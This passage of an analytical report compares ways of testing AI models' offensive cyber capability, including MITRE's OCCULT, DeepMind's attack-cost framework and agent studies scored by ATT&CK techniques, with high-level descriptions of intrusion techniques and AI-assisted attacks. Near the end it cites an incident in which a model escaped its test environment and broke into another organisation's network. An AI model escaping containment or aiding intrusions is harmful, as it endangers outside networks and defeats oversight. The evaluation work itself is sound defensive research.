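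Defenders' responses are harder to account for. Splitting an attack into steps tested months apart can make a system look weaker than it is, because the defenders start afresh each time and can't connect an odd login with a strange update. In a continuous attack, an alarm in the cloud hub might prompt someone to change the stolen password before the attacker could use it again. MITRE's split protection tests give a hint of this effect but don't isolate it.

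Splitting can also make a system look stronger than it is. An intruder who disables the security logs at the start makes every later step easier, and a team that begins with working logs will miss this. Separate tests can also miss the combined effect of several faults. Dispatchers could radio drivers for their positions if their screens failed, or rely on the screens if the radio failed, so each failure would seem tolerable when tested alone. An attacker who caused both at once could halt the service. The manual requires testers to assess what happens when several weaknesses are exploited at once and when effects spread from one system to another.

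Timing also matters because a stolen password may expire before the attacker finds a use for it, or operators may restore the gateway before the lost data affects the mission. The department wants systems to recover within the time the mission allows, so evaluators need to know how long the connected attack would take. They can't calculate this by adding up the lengths of three laboratory sessions, because a real attacker would also need time to work out what to do next, whereas the June team already knew it was supposed to tamper with an update.

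Tests of separate steps are the best guide to the whole attack when each step affects the next only through something testers can specify and reproduce. For example, whether a gateway accepts a particular update file probably doesn't depend on how the attacker learned to make it. Separate tests are least reliable when people can notice the attack and react. A team that can't run the whole attack could still test the link between steps that it doubts most, for example by using the stolen password to send a harmless update to a spare gateway.

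Separate tests can sometimes rule out an attack with more confidence than they can show that one would work. If the attacker must get a tampered update into the gateway, and the gateway rejects all such updates, the attack fails even if every other step succeeds. This holds only if there is no other way in, and the emergency system has at least one, through the vehicle's CAN bus. The department's risk assessments include an analysis of attack paths, which can reveal such alternatives, but analysts may not think of them all.

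### Steps that the testers skip

Testers can also skip a step by using what the department calls a white card. For example, the team might receive a working account so that it can concentrate on what an intruder would do once inside. The Department of War manual allows this when a system is too fragile or too important for the team to break into, or when the team has tried and failed to get in but someone still wants to know how the system would cope with an intruder.

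White cards save time, protect equipment and let testers find serious weaknesses behind a strong outer defence. But they change what a result means. A team might spend a week failing to enter a network, receive an account by white card and then perform nine of the ten techniques on its list. Its technique coverage would be 90%, even though it never broke in. Its failure to break in wouldn't prove that the network is safe either, because a more skilled attacker, or one with six months, might succeed.

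The manual requires teams to report their use of white cards, so readers can separate what the attackers achieved from what the testers gave them. Standard's example also includes simulated stolen cloud credentials. Starting with these is sensible if intelligence shows that adversaries already have real credentials, but the test then doesn't measure how hard they are to steal.

### How the Navy judges a system

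The Navy's operational testers ask whether a system can survive and keep working after a cyber attack. The OPTEVFOR handbook divides this into the system's ability to prevent attacks, mitigate them, recover from them and adapt to new threats. According to the handbook, adaptation is not expected to affect how testers carry out tests, because it depends on how developers maintain the system over time.

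The testing has two main stages. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work with the people responsible for the system to look for weaknesses. A red team then carries out an adversarial assessment. These were the last two of six phases in the department's 2020 guidebook. Its 2025 guidebook for developmental testing replaced the six phases with repeated planning and testing, but the Navy handbook, issued a few months later, still describes them.

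OPTEVFOR prefers to test a system in the environment where people will use it. Simulations and other substitutes may be appropriate once testers have exhausted every option for a real test, and OPTEVFOR must accredit them for the purpose. The rules for developmental testing are less strict, and the Department of War encourages early use of laboratories and cyber ranges. The rules differ because the stages have different purposes. A somewhat unrealistic laboratory can still reveal faults during development, but a laboratory test that finds none is weak evidence that a ship is ready to go to sea.

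The Navy's OPTEVFOR handbook suggests that a retest may be unnecessary if nobody has corrected the known faults, no change has opened a new attack path and no new threat has appeared. A system that OPTEVFOR previously judged "Not Cyber Survivable" keeps that result. A high coverage score can also go out of date when attackers adopt a new technique, even if the system has not changed.

If OPTEVFOR has already tested a computing environment, its staff may consider relying on that test instead of testing a new application inside the environment, provided that the application opens no new attack vectors. They would then concentrate on how well the program protects its information and technology. An application that accepts files from outside, for instance, may fail this condition by giving an attacker a route that didn't exist during the original test.

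### Testing the department's own cyber weapons

The department sets different measures for testing its own offensive cyber capabilities. Instruction 3600.03, the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), took effect in July and covers tools that disrupt an enemy's systems, tools that gain access to them, and the platforms from which operators launch attacks. It lists more than 20 considerations for testing these capabilities but does not include the number of techniques a tool can perform.

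Some considerations, such as performance, reliability and usability, would apply to almost any equipment. Others are specific to attacks. Detectability is how easily someone could notice the tool, and attribution is whether they could trace it to its source. Testers also assess possible harm to systems outside the target, such as civilian infrastructure. "Co-optability" is the potential for someone else to take over and reuse the tool, including how much effort that would require. A tool that can break into every computer on a test range could still be unsuitable if an enemy could capture it and use it against American networks.

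The public instruction doesn't include the criteria for a good result. The department keeps the metrics and methods in a separate guidebook for authorised users. Some results are also hard to obtain before an operation. According to the instruction, for example, battle damage may be observable only in cyberspace that an adversary owns or controls.

Testers may adapt the list to a tool and its planned mission, but they must give a detailed reason for each consideration they leave out. In an emergency, senior commanders can waive some but not all considerations, and the skipped tests must still be done later. A published coverage score would be easier to interpret if researchers had to explain their omissions in the same way.

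Testers also adapt the list to the whole planned operation, or "end-to-end mission thread", and evaluators record the conditions under which the tool would fail to meet the mission's needs. But the Department of War instruction excludes tactics, techniques and procedures, even when they involve one of these tools. Commanders develop those separately, with help from the test results. A tool can therefore pass its tests and still fail in an operation because the operators used it at the wrong moment or chose a poor route through the network.

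This division works well for a conventional tool, which does what its operator tells it to do, but it is harder to maintain for an AI agent. The instruction explicitly covers AI-enabled capabilities and any code that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect. An agent's decision logic includes choosing which technique to try next, so testing the tool would partly test the methods that the instruction leaves out. The instruction also excludes unmodified, publicly available software. Read literally, this exclusion could exempt a public AI model, although adding a harness built to carry out attacks with that model would presumably bring the combination back within the rules.

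## OCCULT: MITRE's tests of language models by ATT&CK tactic

In the spring of 2024, a team at MITRE began using ATT&CK to test language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. Their framework, OCCULT (Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing), is for designing tests of how much a model could contribute to a cyberattack. Michael Kouremetis, who led the project, also led Caldera, MITRE's program for automatic emulation.

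The team started this work because nobody could say with much confidence whether a given model was dangerous. In *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) summed up the usual answer as "maybe but probably not". Many existing tests were capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. A model scores only if it finds the text, so one that gets most of the way scores the same as one that never gets started.

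*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) sets out the framework and reports preliminary results from three prototype tests. The team wanted each test to be tied to a realistic attack and to run automatically on new models, since Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, already hosted about 804,000. Defenders found existing results hard to interpret because they didn't show what a model might do to their own network.

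### Three dimensions

OCCULT classifies each test by its capability area, its use case and the reasoning it demands. The capability area is the part of an attack that the test concerns, and it corresponds to ATT&CK tactics such as Credential Access. The use case is the role the model plays. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* lists the reasoning skills as planning, perceiving the environment, revising actions and generalising to new tasks.

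The model's role makes a large difference even within one tactic. If the goal is to steal passwords, a model acting as a knowledge assistant explains to a human attacker how to do it. A co-orchestrator works with a platform such as Caldera, which carries out the actions. An autonomous operator has to find the passwords and decide what to do with them, with nobody to correct it.

Kouremetis and colleagues rated the role and level of reasoning in each of their tests. The last two columns of the table follow from how the tests work.

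| Test | Role | Reasoning | What it mainly measures | What it leaves empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACTL | Knowledge assistant | Low | Knowledge of techniques | No tactic, but most techniques |
| BloodHound Equivalency | Knowledge assistant | Low | Choice of targets and routes | Nearly everything outside Discovery |
| CyberLayer worm scenario | Co-orchestrator | Medium | Execution of a short sequence | Initial Access, Collection, Exfiltration and Impact |

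The models in CyberLayer chose their own actions, but the team didn't classify any of the three tests as autonomous operation or as requiring a high level of reasoning. As a result, no test fell in the part of the grid that best describes an AI intruder working alone.

### TACTL: questions about techniques

The Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL) is a multiple-choice exam. An expert in simulated attacks wrote the questions around scenarios, one of which is about taking control of a Windows domain. The test software changes details such as user names and IP addresses, so a model can't simply repeat a memorised answer.

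That scenario covered all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had in 2024, but only 46 techniques. That is at most about a fifth of the 227 techniques in the current catalogue, because some of the 46 may be sub-techniques. The models answered 70% of the questions correctly on average. They did well on gathering information about a victim's network and badly on Brute Force (guessing passwords).

Cyber Security News reports results for the 2025 version, which had 30 questions about 44 techniques, so some answers must count towards more than one technique. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, answered every question correctly, while Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, scored 60%. On a longer version with 183 questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8% (168 correct answers) and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.2% (156 correct answers).

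The perfect score on the short version is less impressive than it looks, because a model with a 92% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 30 right about one time in twelve. The longer test gives a better estimate, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as the first model they had found to exceed 90%.

The total also doesn't show which techniques the models got wrong. Their average accuracy was below 50% on two ways of obtaining passwords, password spraying and Kerberoasting. In password spraying, an attacker tries a common password on many accounts. In Kerberoasting, the attacker requests a ticket encrypted with a service account's password from the Windows login system, then tries to guess that password offline. Failing at both could stop an intrusion early.

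### BloodHound Equivalency: finding a route

BloodHound is a program that maps the accounts, groups and permissions in a Windows network and finds routes an attacker could take through them. MITRE's second test measures whether a language model can do the same analysis by reading the data.

The testers generate a random, artificial network and store its details in a database. BloodHound answers 12 standard queries about it, such as which groups the most valuable accounts belong to. The model receives each query in plain English and has to extract the answer from the data, which averages about 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The testers treat BloodHound's answer as correct and count how many items the model's answer shares with it. Each model answers each query three times.

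According to Cyber Security News, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B identified 52.5% of high-value targets in OCCULT's tests, but it was only 35% accurate when asked for the most privileged users vulnerable to Kerberoasting. GBHackers' *MITRE Releases OCCULT Framework to Address AI Security Challenges* (2025) reports that Mixtral 8x22B reached 60% on simple tasks and did worse on complex ones.

This test comes closer than TACTL to the decisions an intruder has to make, because the right target depends on the particular network. But the model doesn't act on its answer. A low score isn't very reassuring, because a real attacker would probably give the model access to BloodHound, which it doesn't have in the test.

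### CyberLayer: acting in a simulated network

In the third test, the model has to act in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulator of computer networks. It offers more than 60 actions based on real tools and records every event. It can also generate networks with different layouts, users and firewall rules, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising a single route.

In the 2024 version of the "worm" scenario, the model starts on one computer and has to move to another without guidance. The testers ran each model 15 times and counted the actions it took. According to Cyber Security News, the 2025 version involved esentutl.exe, a legitimate Windows program that intruders can use to copy files between machines. Because the program is already on the victim's computer, intruders who use it need to bring in fewer suspicious tools.

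Llama 3.1 70B reached the goal in 8 steps and left 32 artifacts, or traces that a defender could find. Cohere's Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200. Most of the difference comes from the number of steps, since Llama left four artifacts per step and Command R+ left about six. Cyber Security News also reports that the models set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators.

According to GBHackers, an agent that chose actions at random needed 130 steps to reach the goal. The comparison suggests that Llama chose its actions sensibly. Since an agent could also reach the goal by luck, the number of steps is more informative than whether the model succeeded. In a defended network, an intruder who tried 130 random actions would probably attract attention long before making progress.

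CyberLayer is the only one of the three tests in which a model has to use the result of one action to choose the next. The chain of actions is short, though, because the worm scenario starts after the break-in and ends when the model reaches the second machine, before it has stolen or damaged anything. MITRE aims for skills in the simulator to transfer directly to real networks, but good results in the simulator don't show that they do.

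### From a right answer to a working attack

Suppose a multiple-choice question describes an intruder with an ordinary employee's account and asks how to obtain a more powerful one. A model can answer by recognising Kerberoasting among the options, but the question doesn't test any of the steps at which an agent carrying out the attack could fail. The agent needs a working account to begin with. It then has to find the service accounts, notice if a request fails, pass the ticket to a password-guessing program and use any password it recovers. If the password is too strong to guess, the agent has to abandon the attempt and find another way.

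The OCCULT team accept this limit. SC Media quotes them as saying "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient", because an attacker also has to perceive the state of a network, combine information and use tools.

Questions can also test the order of an attack. *AttackSeqBench* (2025) describes a sequence and asks a model to infer a tactic or technique, or to judge whether a certain procedure is likely to occur in it. This requires more than recalling a definition, but a model could get full marks without running a command. By contrast, the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) makes agents complete practical challenges. In its tests, performance varied greatly with subtle changes to the prompt or the environment, and a single exam score can conceal this unreliability.

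Research on Incalmo shows more directly that knowledge is not enough. Incalmo sits between a model and a network and translates the model's general instructions into specific commands. Anthropic describes a study of six models in ten simulated networks, most with 25 to 50 computers. With Incalmo, models carried out multi-stage attacks in nine of the ten networks. Without such a layer, models of this kind generally failed to reach even partial goals, according to Campus Technology's *Research* (2025). The layer didn't change what the models had learned about attacks, but it supplied expertise of its own, so some of the credit belongs to the people who built it.

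A model with a high TACTL score may therefore be unable to break into anything, and one with an unimpressive score may become dangerous when someone gives it better tools. A high score mainly shows that ignorance of the listed techniques is unlikely to be limiting the model.

That knowledge can still be useful to an attacker who works out how the steps of an attack fit together. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported on LameHug, malware that it linked to the Russian military hacking group APT28. The malware sent prewritten task descriptions in ordinary language to a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which turned them into commands. Gianpaolo Russo of the OCCULT team told Infosecurity Magazine that human operators had scripted all the control and left only low-level activities to the model.

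People can also decide the order of steps during an attack. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang et al., 2026) describes a nine-month Chinese campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude for 12 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics. Claude gave technical advice, wrote code and helped with planning. The number of tactics shows how widely the attackers used Claude, but not whether it could have run the campaign alone.

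An assistant's knowledge doesn't always help the person using it, though. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND study in which people attempted offensive cyber tasks with help from 2025 models. The help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never completed the harder challenges. By April 2026, the researchers found, AI agents had made such capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. These models were newer and also worked as agents rather than assistants, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

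### OCCULT since 2025

The models in the OCCULT paper are now old, and their scores are of historical interest. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, warns in *CyScenarioBench* that leading models' scores on existing cyber benchmarks are gradually becoming too high to distinguish one model from another. It also criticises traditional benchmarks for using isolated tasks that miss the dependencies in a real campaign. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) object to question-and-answer tests for similar reasons in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, and measure agents' progress through whole networks instead.

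MITRE extended OCCULT after the paper. By August 2025, the team had connected its simulation environment to Caldera and BloodHound and added software to record what a model does. Marissa Dotter, a lead AI engineer at MITRE who works on OCCULT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the team wanted to collect a model's reasoning, its use of tools and its effects on the network. Such records could show, for example, whether an agent failed because it chose the wrong technique or because it mistyped a command for the right one.

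The team also planned to test more models, share their tools and perhaps set up a centre for evaluating cyber agents. As of early December 2026, MITRE does not seem to have published a second OCCULT paper or publicly released the tests. According to the author notes in Bahrami and colleagues, Kouremetis has since moved to the company Dreadnode, where he builds offensive cyber agents and evaluations.

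Other researchers mention OCCULT, but there is little sign that they use its tests. A survey of benchmarks, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents (2025)*, describes it, and *CritBench (2026)*, a framework for testing models on the control systems of electrical substations, cites it. AI developers also distinguish between knowledge and execution in their evaluations. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (2026)* divides its automated cyber tests into theoretical knowledge and practical application, and adds attacks by human experts in realistic environments.

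OCCULT was supposed to give evaluators a common standard. Outsiders can adopt its three dimensions, but without the TACTL questions and the CyberLayer simulator, they can't run the same tests on a new model and compare the scores.

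## Google DeepMind's framework: choosing tests by attack stage and attacker cost

Sorting tests by ATT&CK tactic, as OCCULT does, doesn't show which tactics matter most to an attacker. In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed to answer this by working out what each part of an attack costs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could make expensive attacks cheap. Finding a software flaw that nobody else knows about can take an expert months, which puts some attacks beyond most criminals. If a model could do much of that work, many more people could attempt those attacks.

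Rodriguez and colleagues want to track the price of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, an idea borrowed from how economists measure inflation with a basket of goods. Their method is to choose the attacks, find the stages that cost attackers most, test models on those stages, and combine the results into a score for how much a model lowers an attacker's costs.

### Choosing the attacks

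The researchers started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group from over 20 countries. The data include requests that known hacking groups made to Gemini, Google's own model. Many of the requests were modest, such as looking up published software flaws, adding encryption to malware, writing more convincing fraudulent emails, installing an Outlook plug-in without the user noticing, or automating the theft of data from Gmail accounts the attackers had already broken into.

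These are 12,000 attempts to get help, not 12,000 attacks. They show where attackers thought a model might be useful, but they are weak evidence of which tasks are expensive for attackers, since people may well ask for help with easy tasks because models do those best.

The team therefore added a public database of major incidents and the breach records of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They favoured kinds of attack that are common, do serious harm and would probably benefit from AI, and arrived at seven:

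- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers

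The categories overlap. For example, the paper lists a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot under phishing, though it could equally have been classed as malware. The overlap matters less than it would if the categories were used for counting, because they only ensure that the basket contains a reasonable mix of attacks.

### Pricing thirteen attacks

The team then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for an attacker. They divided each attack into the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain and made an initial list of bottlenecks from Mandiant's records. The bottlenecks for a zero-day attack, for example, include finding the flaw, writing a reliable exploit (code that uses the flaw) and attacking before the software's maker can fix it.

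To check the list, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the days of work and money each stage would require, assuming that a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI. The experts gave ranges and rated their own confidence, and a second expert reviewed or commented on every case. The team converted days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost.

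| Kill chain stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious file or tool | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the victim | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
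| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and Control | Communicates with the compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on Objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Weaponization and reconnaissance together account for more than half of the average attack's cost. Excluding SolarWinds, as in the last row, lowers the average cost of Actions on Objectives from $525,000 to $16,500 and its share of the total from 17.6% to 11%. Because one case can change the dollar figures this much, they are a poor guide to a typical attack. The shares are somewhat more reliable.

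### One expensive task against five cheap ones

Rodriguez and colleagues use the kill chain and ATT&CK to decide where to look. This use is common. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes both as ways to work out how an attacker might exploit a model. Rodriguez and colleagues add a reason to care more about some entries than others. ATT&CK has entries for both developing an exploit, which can take months, and checking whether a machine is online, which takes a single ping, and technique coverage counts each of them once.

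Suppose a gang wants to steal customer records from a parcel company. Writing an exploit for the company's remote-access server takes 60 days. Five other tasks, such as looking up the staff and copying out the records, take two days each. The whole attack takes 70 days, and labour costs $2,000 a day, roughly the survey's salary divided by the working days in a year. Model A can do only the five short tasks, and Model B can only write the exploit.

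| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Days saved | 10 | 60 |
| Days of human work left | 60 | 10 |
| Money saved | $20,000 | $120,000 |

Model A covers five times as many techniques as Model B, but Model B saves the gang six times as many days. Even a model that only halved the work on the exploit would save 30 days, three times as many as Model A. Neither model could carry out the attack alone, because Model A could not get in and Model B could not carry out the steps that follow.

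The ranking also depends on how many companies the gang attacks. If 100 parcel companies use the same server, the gang writes the exploit once but repeats the other tasks 100 times. Model A then saves 1,000 days, while Model B still saves 60. They save the same amount at six companies. A stage's share of the cost of one attack doesn't reflect this. However, Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring whether a model can repeat a task across many targets, which would help.

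Attacker cost is also more useful than a count of techniques for deciding what to defend. If models lower the cost of reconnaissance but exploits remain costly, a company can expect more attackers to know its staff by name, and can train people for that. The paper also suggests using the results in adversary emulation. A red team imitating APT42, an Iranian espionage group, would combine the group's known techniques with evidence about which of them AI makes less costly.

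### Fifty tests and their results

The team took 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that builds such tests. Because the challenges were not public, the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some required it to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine. Others required it to work without alerting security software or to reach a broader goal in a simulated network. All used the capture-the-flag format, in which the model has to find hidden text. It received a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools, and had 30 turns with one command per turn.

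The paper lists about 30 representative methods that the challenges exercise, across all seven stages. Some are ATT&CK techniques, such as Active Scanning, while others are types of software flaw, such as weak randomness. The list gives an idea of the tests' breadth, but it can't be converted into an ATT&CK coverage figure.

The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now long out of date. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The paper reports only percentages for each skill, so the counts below are worked out from those. They are the only counts that fit the percentages and add up to 11, assuming that each challenge belongs to one group.

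| Skill | Success rate | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.1% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

With groups this small, one more success in reconnaissance would have doubled the rate. The model often failed because of simple errors, such as typing the wrong option or inventing a parameter. It also fell back on generic strategies and got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the model did better at operational security because those challenges required fewer long sequences of commands with exact syntax. If so, the ranking of the four skills partly reflects how the testers designed the challenges.

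Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks. They also saw significant potential for AI in evasion and in keeping a foothold, and thought that evaluators paid too little attention to these and too much to exploiting vulnerabilities.

That last point fits awkwardly with the cost survey. According to the paper, the model's skill at evasion matters mainly during Installation and Command and Control, the two stages with the lowest costs, which together make up about a tenth of the total. On those figures, even a perfect score would save an attacker little. The better argument for testing evasion is that the survey covered the cost of the work but not the risk of losing that work if the attack is detected. For example, the gang may lose 68 days of work if the parcel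 company notices them on day 69.

The fourth step is the least developed. Rodriguez and colleagues define a "cost differential score" that would combine the results across all the attacks, but they give no value for it. Instead, they publish a colour-coded chart of potential savings by stage. The headline figure of 11 out of 50 counts every challenge equally, regardless of how much its stage costs an attacker. It also leaves out the weights the researchers gave individual techniques based on how often they occur in real attacks.

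### Google's later model reports

Google soon began testing its own models with the challenges. By July 2025, one of its model cards (documents published alongside new models) included all 50 challenges under the headings of reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Google's safety reports follow a separate policy with a similar name, the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists cybersecurity as one of the policy's four areas of severe risk. For each area, the policy defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. The main result is therefore whether a model has reached one of these levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the "alert threshold" for cyber capabilities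 but stayed below the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches the critical level, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

The cybersecurity chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) sets out threat models, which describe how attackers might misuse the model, before assessing it against the critical level. It also covers tests by outsiders. The 2025 framework similarly starts from attacks and then chooses tests. But a threshold is less useful to a defender than a result for each stage, because a company that learns a model has reached an alert threshold still doesn't know whether to worry about better phishing or cheaper exploits.

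Google's newer figures are also hard to compare with the old ones. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google at first restricted to vetted defenders, scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro. That benchmark tests a model's work on software vulnerabilities, whereas the 50 challenges covered a wider range of skills. The nearest equivalent is Gemini 2.0 Flash's 6.25% for exploiting vulnerabilities, but the problems were different, so the two scores can't measure the size of the improvement. Still, Google now advertises what was its model's weakest skill in 2025. By the cost argument, that matters more than a long list of cheap techniques would, because finding flaws and writing exploits are among an attacker's most expensive tasks.

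### Objections to the method

Rodriguez and colleagues admit that estimating the cost of a stage is "subjective and context-dependent". They sensibly tried to limit the problem by having every expert imagine the same attacker, asking for ranges, and using both breach records and a survey. They also state their assumptions, so readers can substitute their own. But all ten experts worked at Google and may share blind spots that a review by another colleague wouldn't reveal. The attacker they imagined, who pays $500,000 a year for labour, is also unusual. A criminal gang pays much less, so anything it has to buy, such as hardware, makes up a larger share of its costs. An intelligence agency may already have a suitable exploit.

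The survey doesn't represent the whole basket either. The researchers picked the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, and none was mainly a denial-of-service or cross-site scripting attack. The paper's appendix lists bottlenecks for six of the seven kinds of attack, omitting cross-site scripting.

The tests also examine parts of an attack separately, so they leave the same doubt about the links between steps as the Defense Department's split tests. Some challenges do use simulated networks, where success usually requires several skills and a plan. But Rodriguez and colleagues' results by skill don't separate those challenges from the rest, so readers can't tell how well the model did when it had to chain its actions.

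How much this matters depends on who is using the model. A skilled human attacker can connect the stages and hand only the expensive one to the model, as the gang would with Model B, so testing that stage alone is reasonable in that case. For an agent working without a human, cheaper stages may not be enough.

The method also assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones. Records of past attacks show the routes that were practical for people. Reading every file on every machine in search of a forgotten password is usually too tedious for a human, so it will seldom appear in the records, but an agent could do it with little effort. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from a consultancy that works on cyber defence, describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model found new vulnerabilities by itself, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.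 None of the 13 attacks in the survey began with a security test going wrong.

Reducing the human work needed for some stages will also change which stages count as bottlenecks. Once Model B has written the exploit, the attack on the parcel company needs only ten days of human work, and each of the five short tasks is 20% of that. All five now pass the 10% threshold, so the tests that were worth running before Model B are no longer the right ones.

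Rodriguez and colleagues expect this. They write that AI will change the cost of each stage and that attackers will adapt, and they plan to keep revising the attacks, the bottlenecks and the tests. But revisions based on new incidents will always come late, because an attack has to happen before it can be added to the basket. Their criterion of choosing attacks that AI is likely to help with is more forward-looking, but it depends on the researchers correctly predicting what models will be good at.

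## Agents scored on the ATT&CK techniques they execute

Google DeepMind's researchers chose which skills to test in advance. Another approach is to let an agent attack a network and then list the ATT&CK techniques it used. Five recent studies do this or something close to it, but they count different things. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the studies' methods now matter more than their scores.

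### Resemblance to a real group

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had an agent pose as five state-backed hacking groups: APT28, APT29 and Sandworm from Russia, APT41 from China and Lazarus from North Korea. The agent always ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness from the security company Alias Robotics. Its instructions described each group's habits, based on the group's ATT&CK page.

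Each "group" attacked two cyber ranges: an office network of about 20 machines and a military exercise network of about 15. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in half the runs and alias2-mini, a much smaller model, in the other half. Each combination ran once, for about five and a half hours, giving 20 runs in total.

The researchers compared the techniques they observed with the group's profile, the list of techniques that ATT&CK attributes to it. They used two ratios:

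$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{observed techniques that are in the profile}}{\text{all observed techniques}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{observed techniques that are in the profile}}{\text{all techniques in the profile}}$$

Precision falls when the agent uses techniques the group isn't known for, and recall falls when it omits techniques the group uses. Recall is therefore a form of technique coverage, measured against the group's profile.

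On the office network, precision ranged from 55% for Lazarus (21 of 38 techniques) to 80% for APT29 (33 of 41). Recall was much lower, at 4% to 34% of the profile in individual runs, even though the researchers had removed techniques that the ranges couldn't support, such as attacks on phones.

The recall figures suggest that investigators would be unlikely to mistake the agent for the real groups, though Balassone and colleagues conclude that they plausibly could. The researchers also write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". Every run relied on the same early scanning and password guessing, whichever group the agent was imitating. High precision is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because many groups use the same common techniques. An agent posing as APT28 might match APT29's profile almost as well, but the published figures compare each agent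 only with its assigned group.

Neither ratio measures whether the intrusion worked. Suppose a group's profile has ten techniques and the objective is to copy a payroll database from a second server. Agent A performs eight of the ten, plus two others. The two it misses are stealing a password and logging in to another machine, so it never leaves the first computer. Agent B gets in by a method outside the profile, then steals a password, logs in to the server and copies the database.

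| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques observed | 10 | 4 |
| Of these, in the profile | 8 | 3 |
| Precision | 80% | 75% |
| Recall | 80% | 30% |
| Database copied | No | Yes |

Agent A scores higher on both ratios but still fails. Even 100% recall wouldn't guarantee success, because an agent could steal a password that doesn't work on the payroll server.

### One agent, from 3 techniques to 41

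Balassone and colleagues also counted the machines that the agent took over completely. On the office network, it took over between 2 and 12 in every run. On the military network, it took over none in nine of the ten runs, and two in the tenth, after the defender's session had ended. The researchers attributed the difference to the layout of the networks. The military network had strictly separated segments, while an intruder could move easily around the office network, which also contained preset passwords that the defender didn't always change.

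The table shows six of the 20 runs.

| Posing as | Network | Defender | Techniques | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | Office | alias2-mini | 41 | 12 |
| APT29 | Office | alias2-mini | 16 | 6 |
| APT29 | Office | Opus 4.6 | 31 | 3 |
| Sandworm | Office | Opus 4.6 | 30 | 2 |
| APT41 | Military | alias2-mini | 24 | 0 |
| APT28 | Military | Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 |

The count ranges from 3 to 41, even though every row uses the same attacking model and harness. The count partly measures the network, because an agent can't show what it would do with a stolen password if it never gets one in that network.

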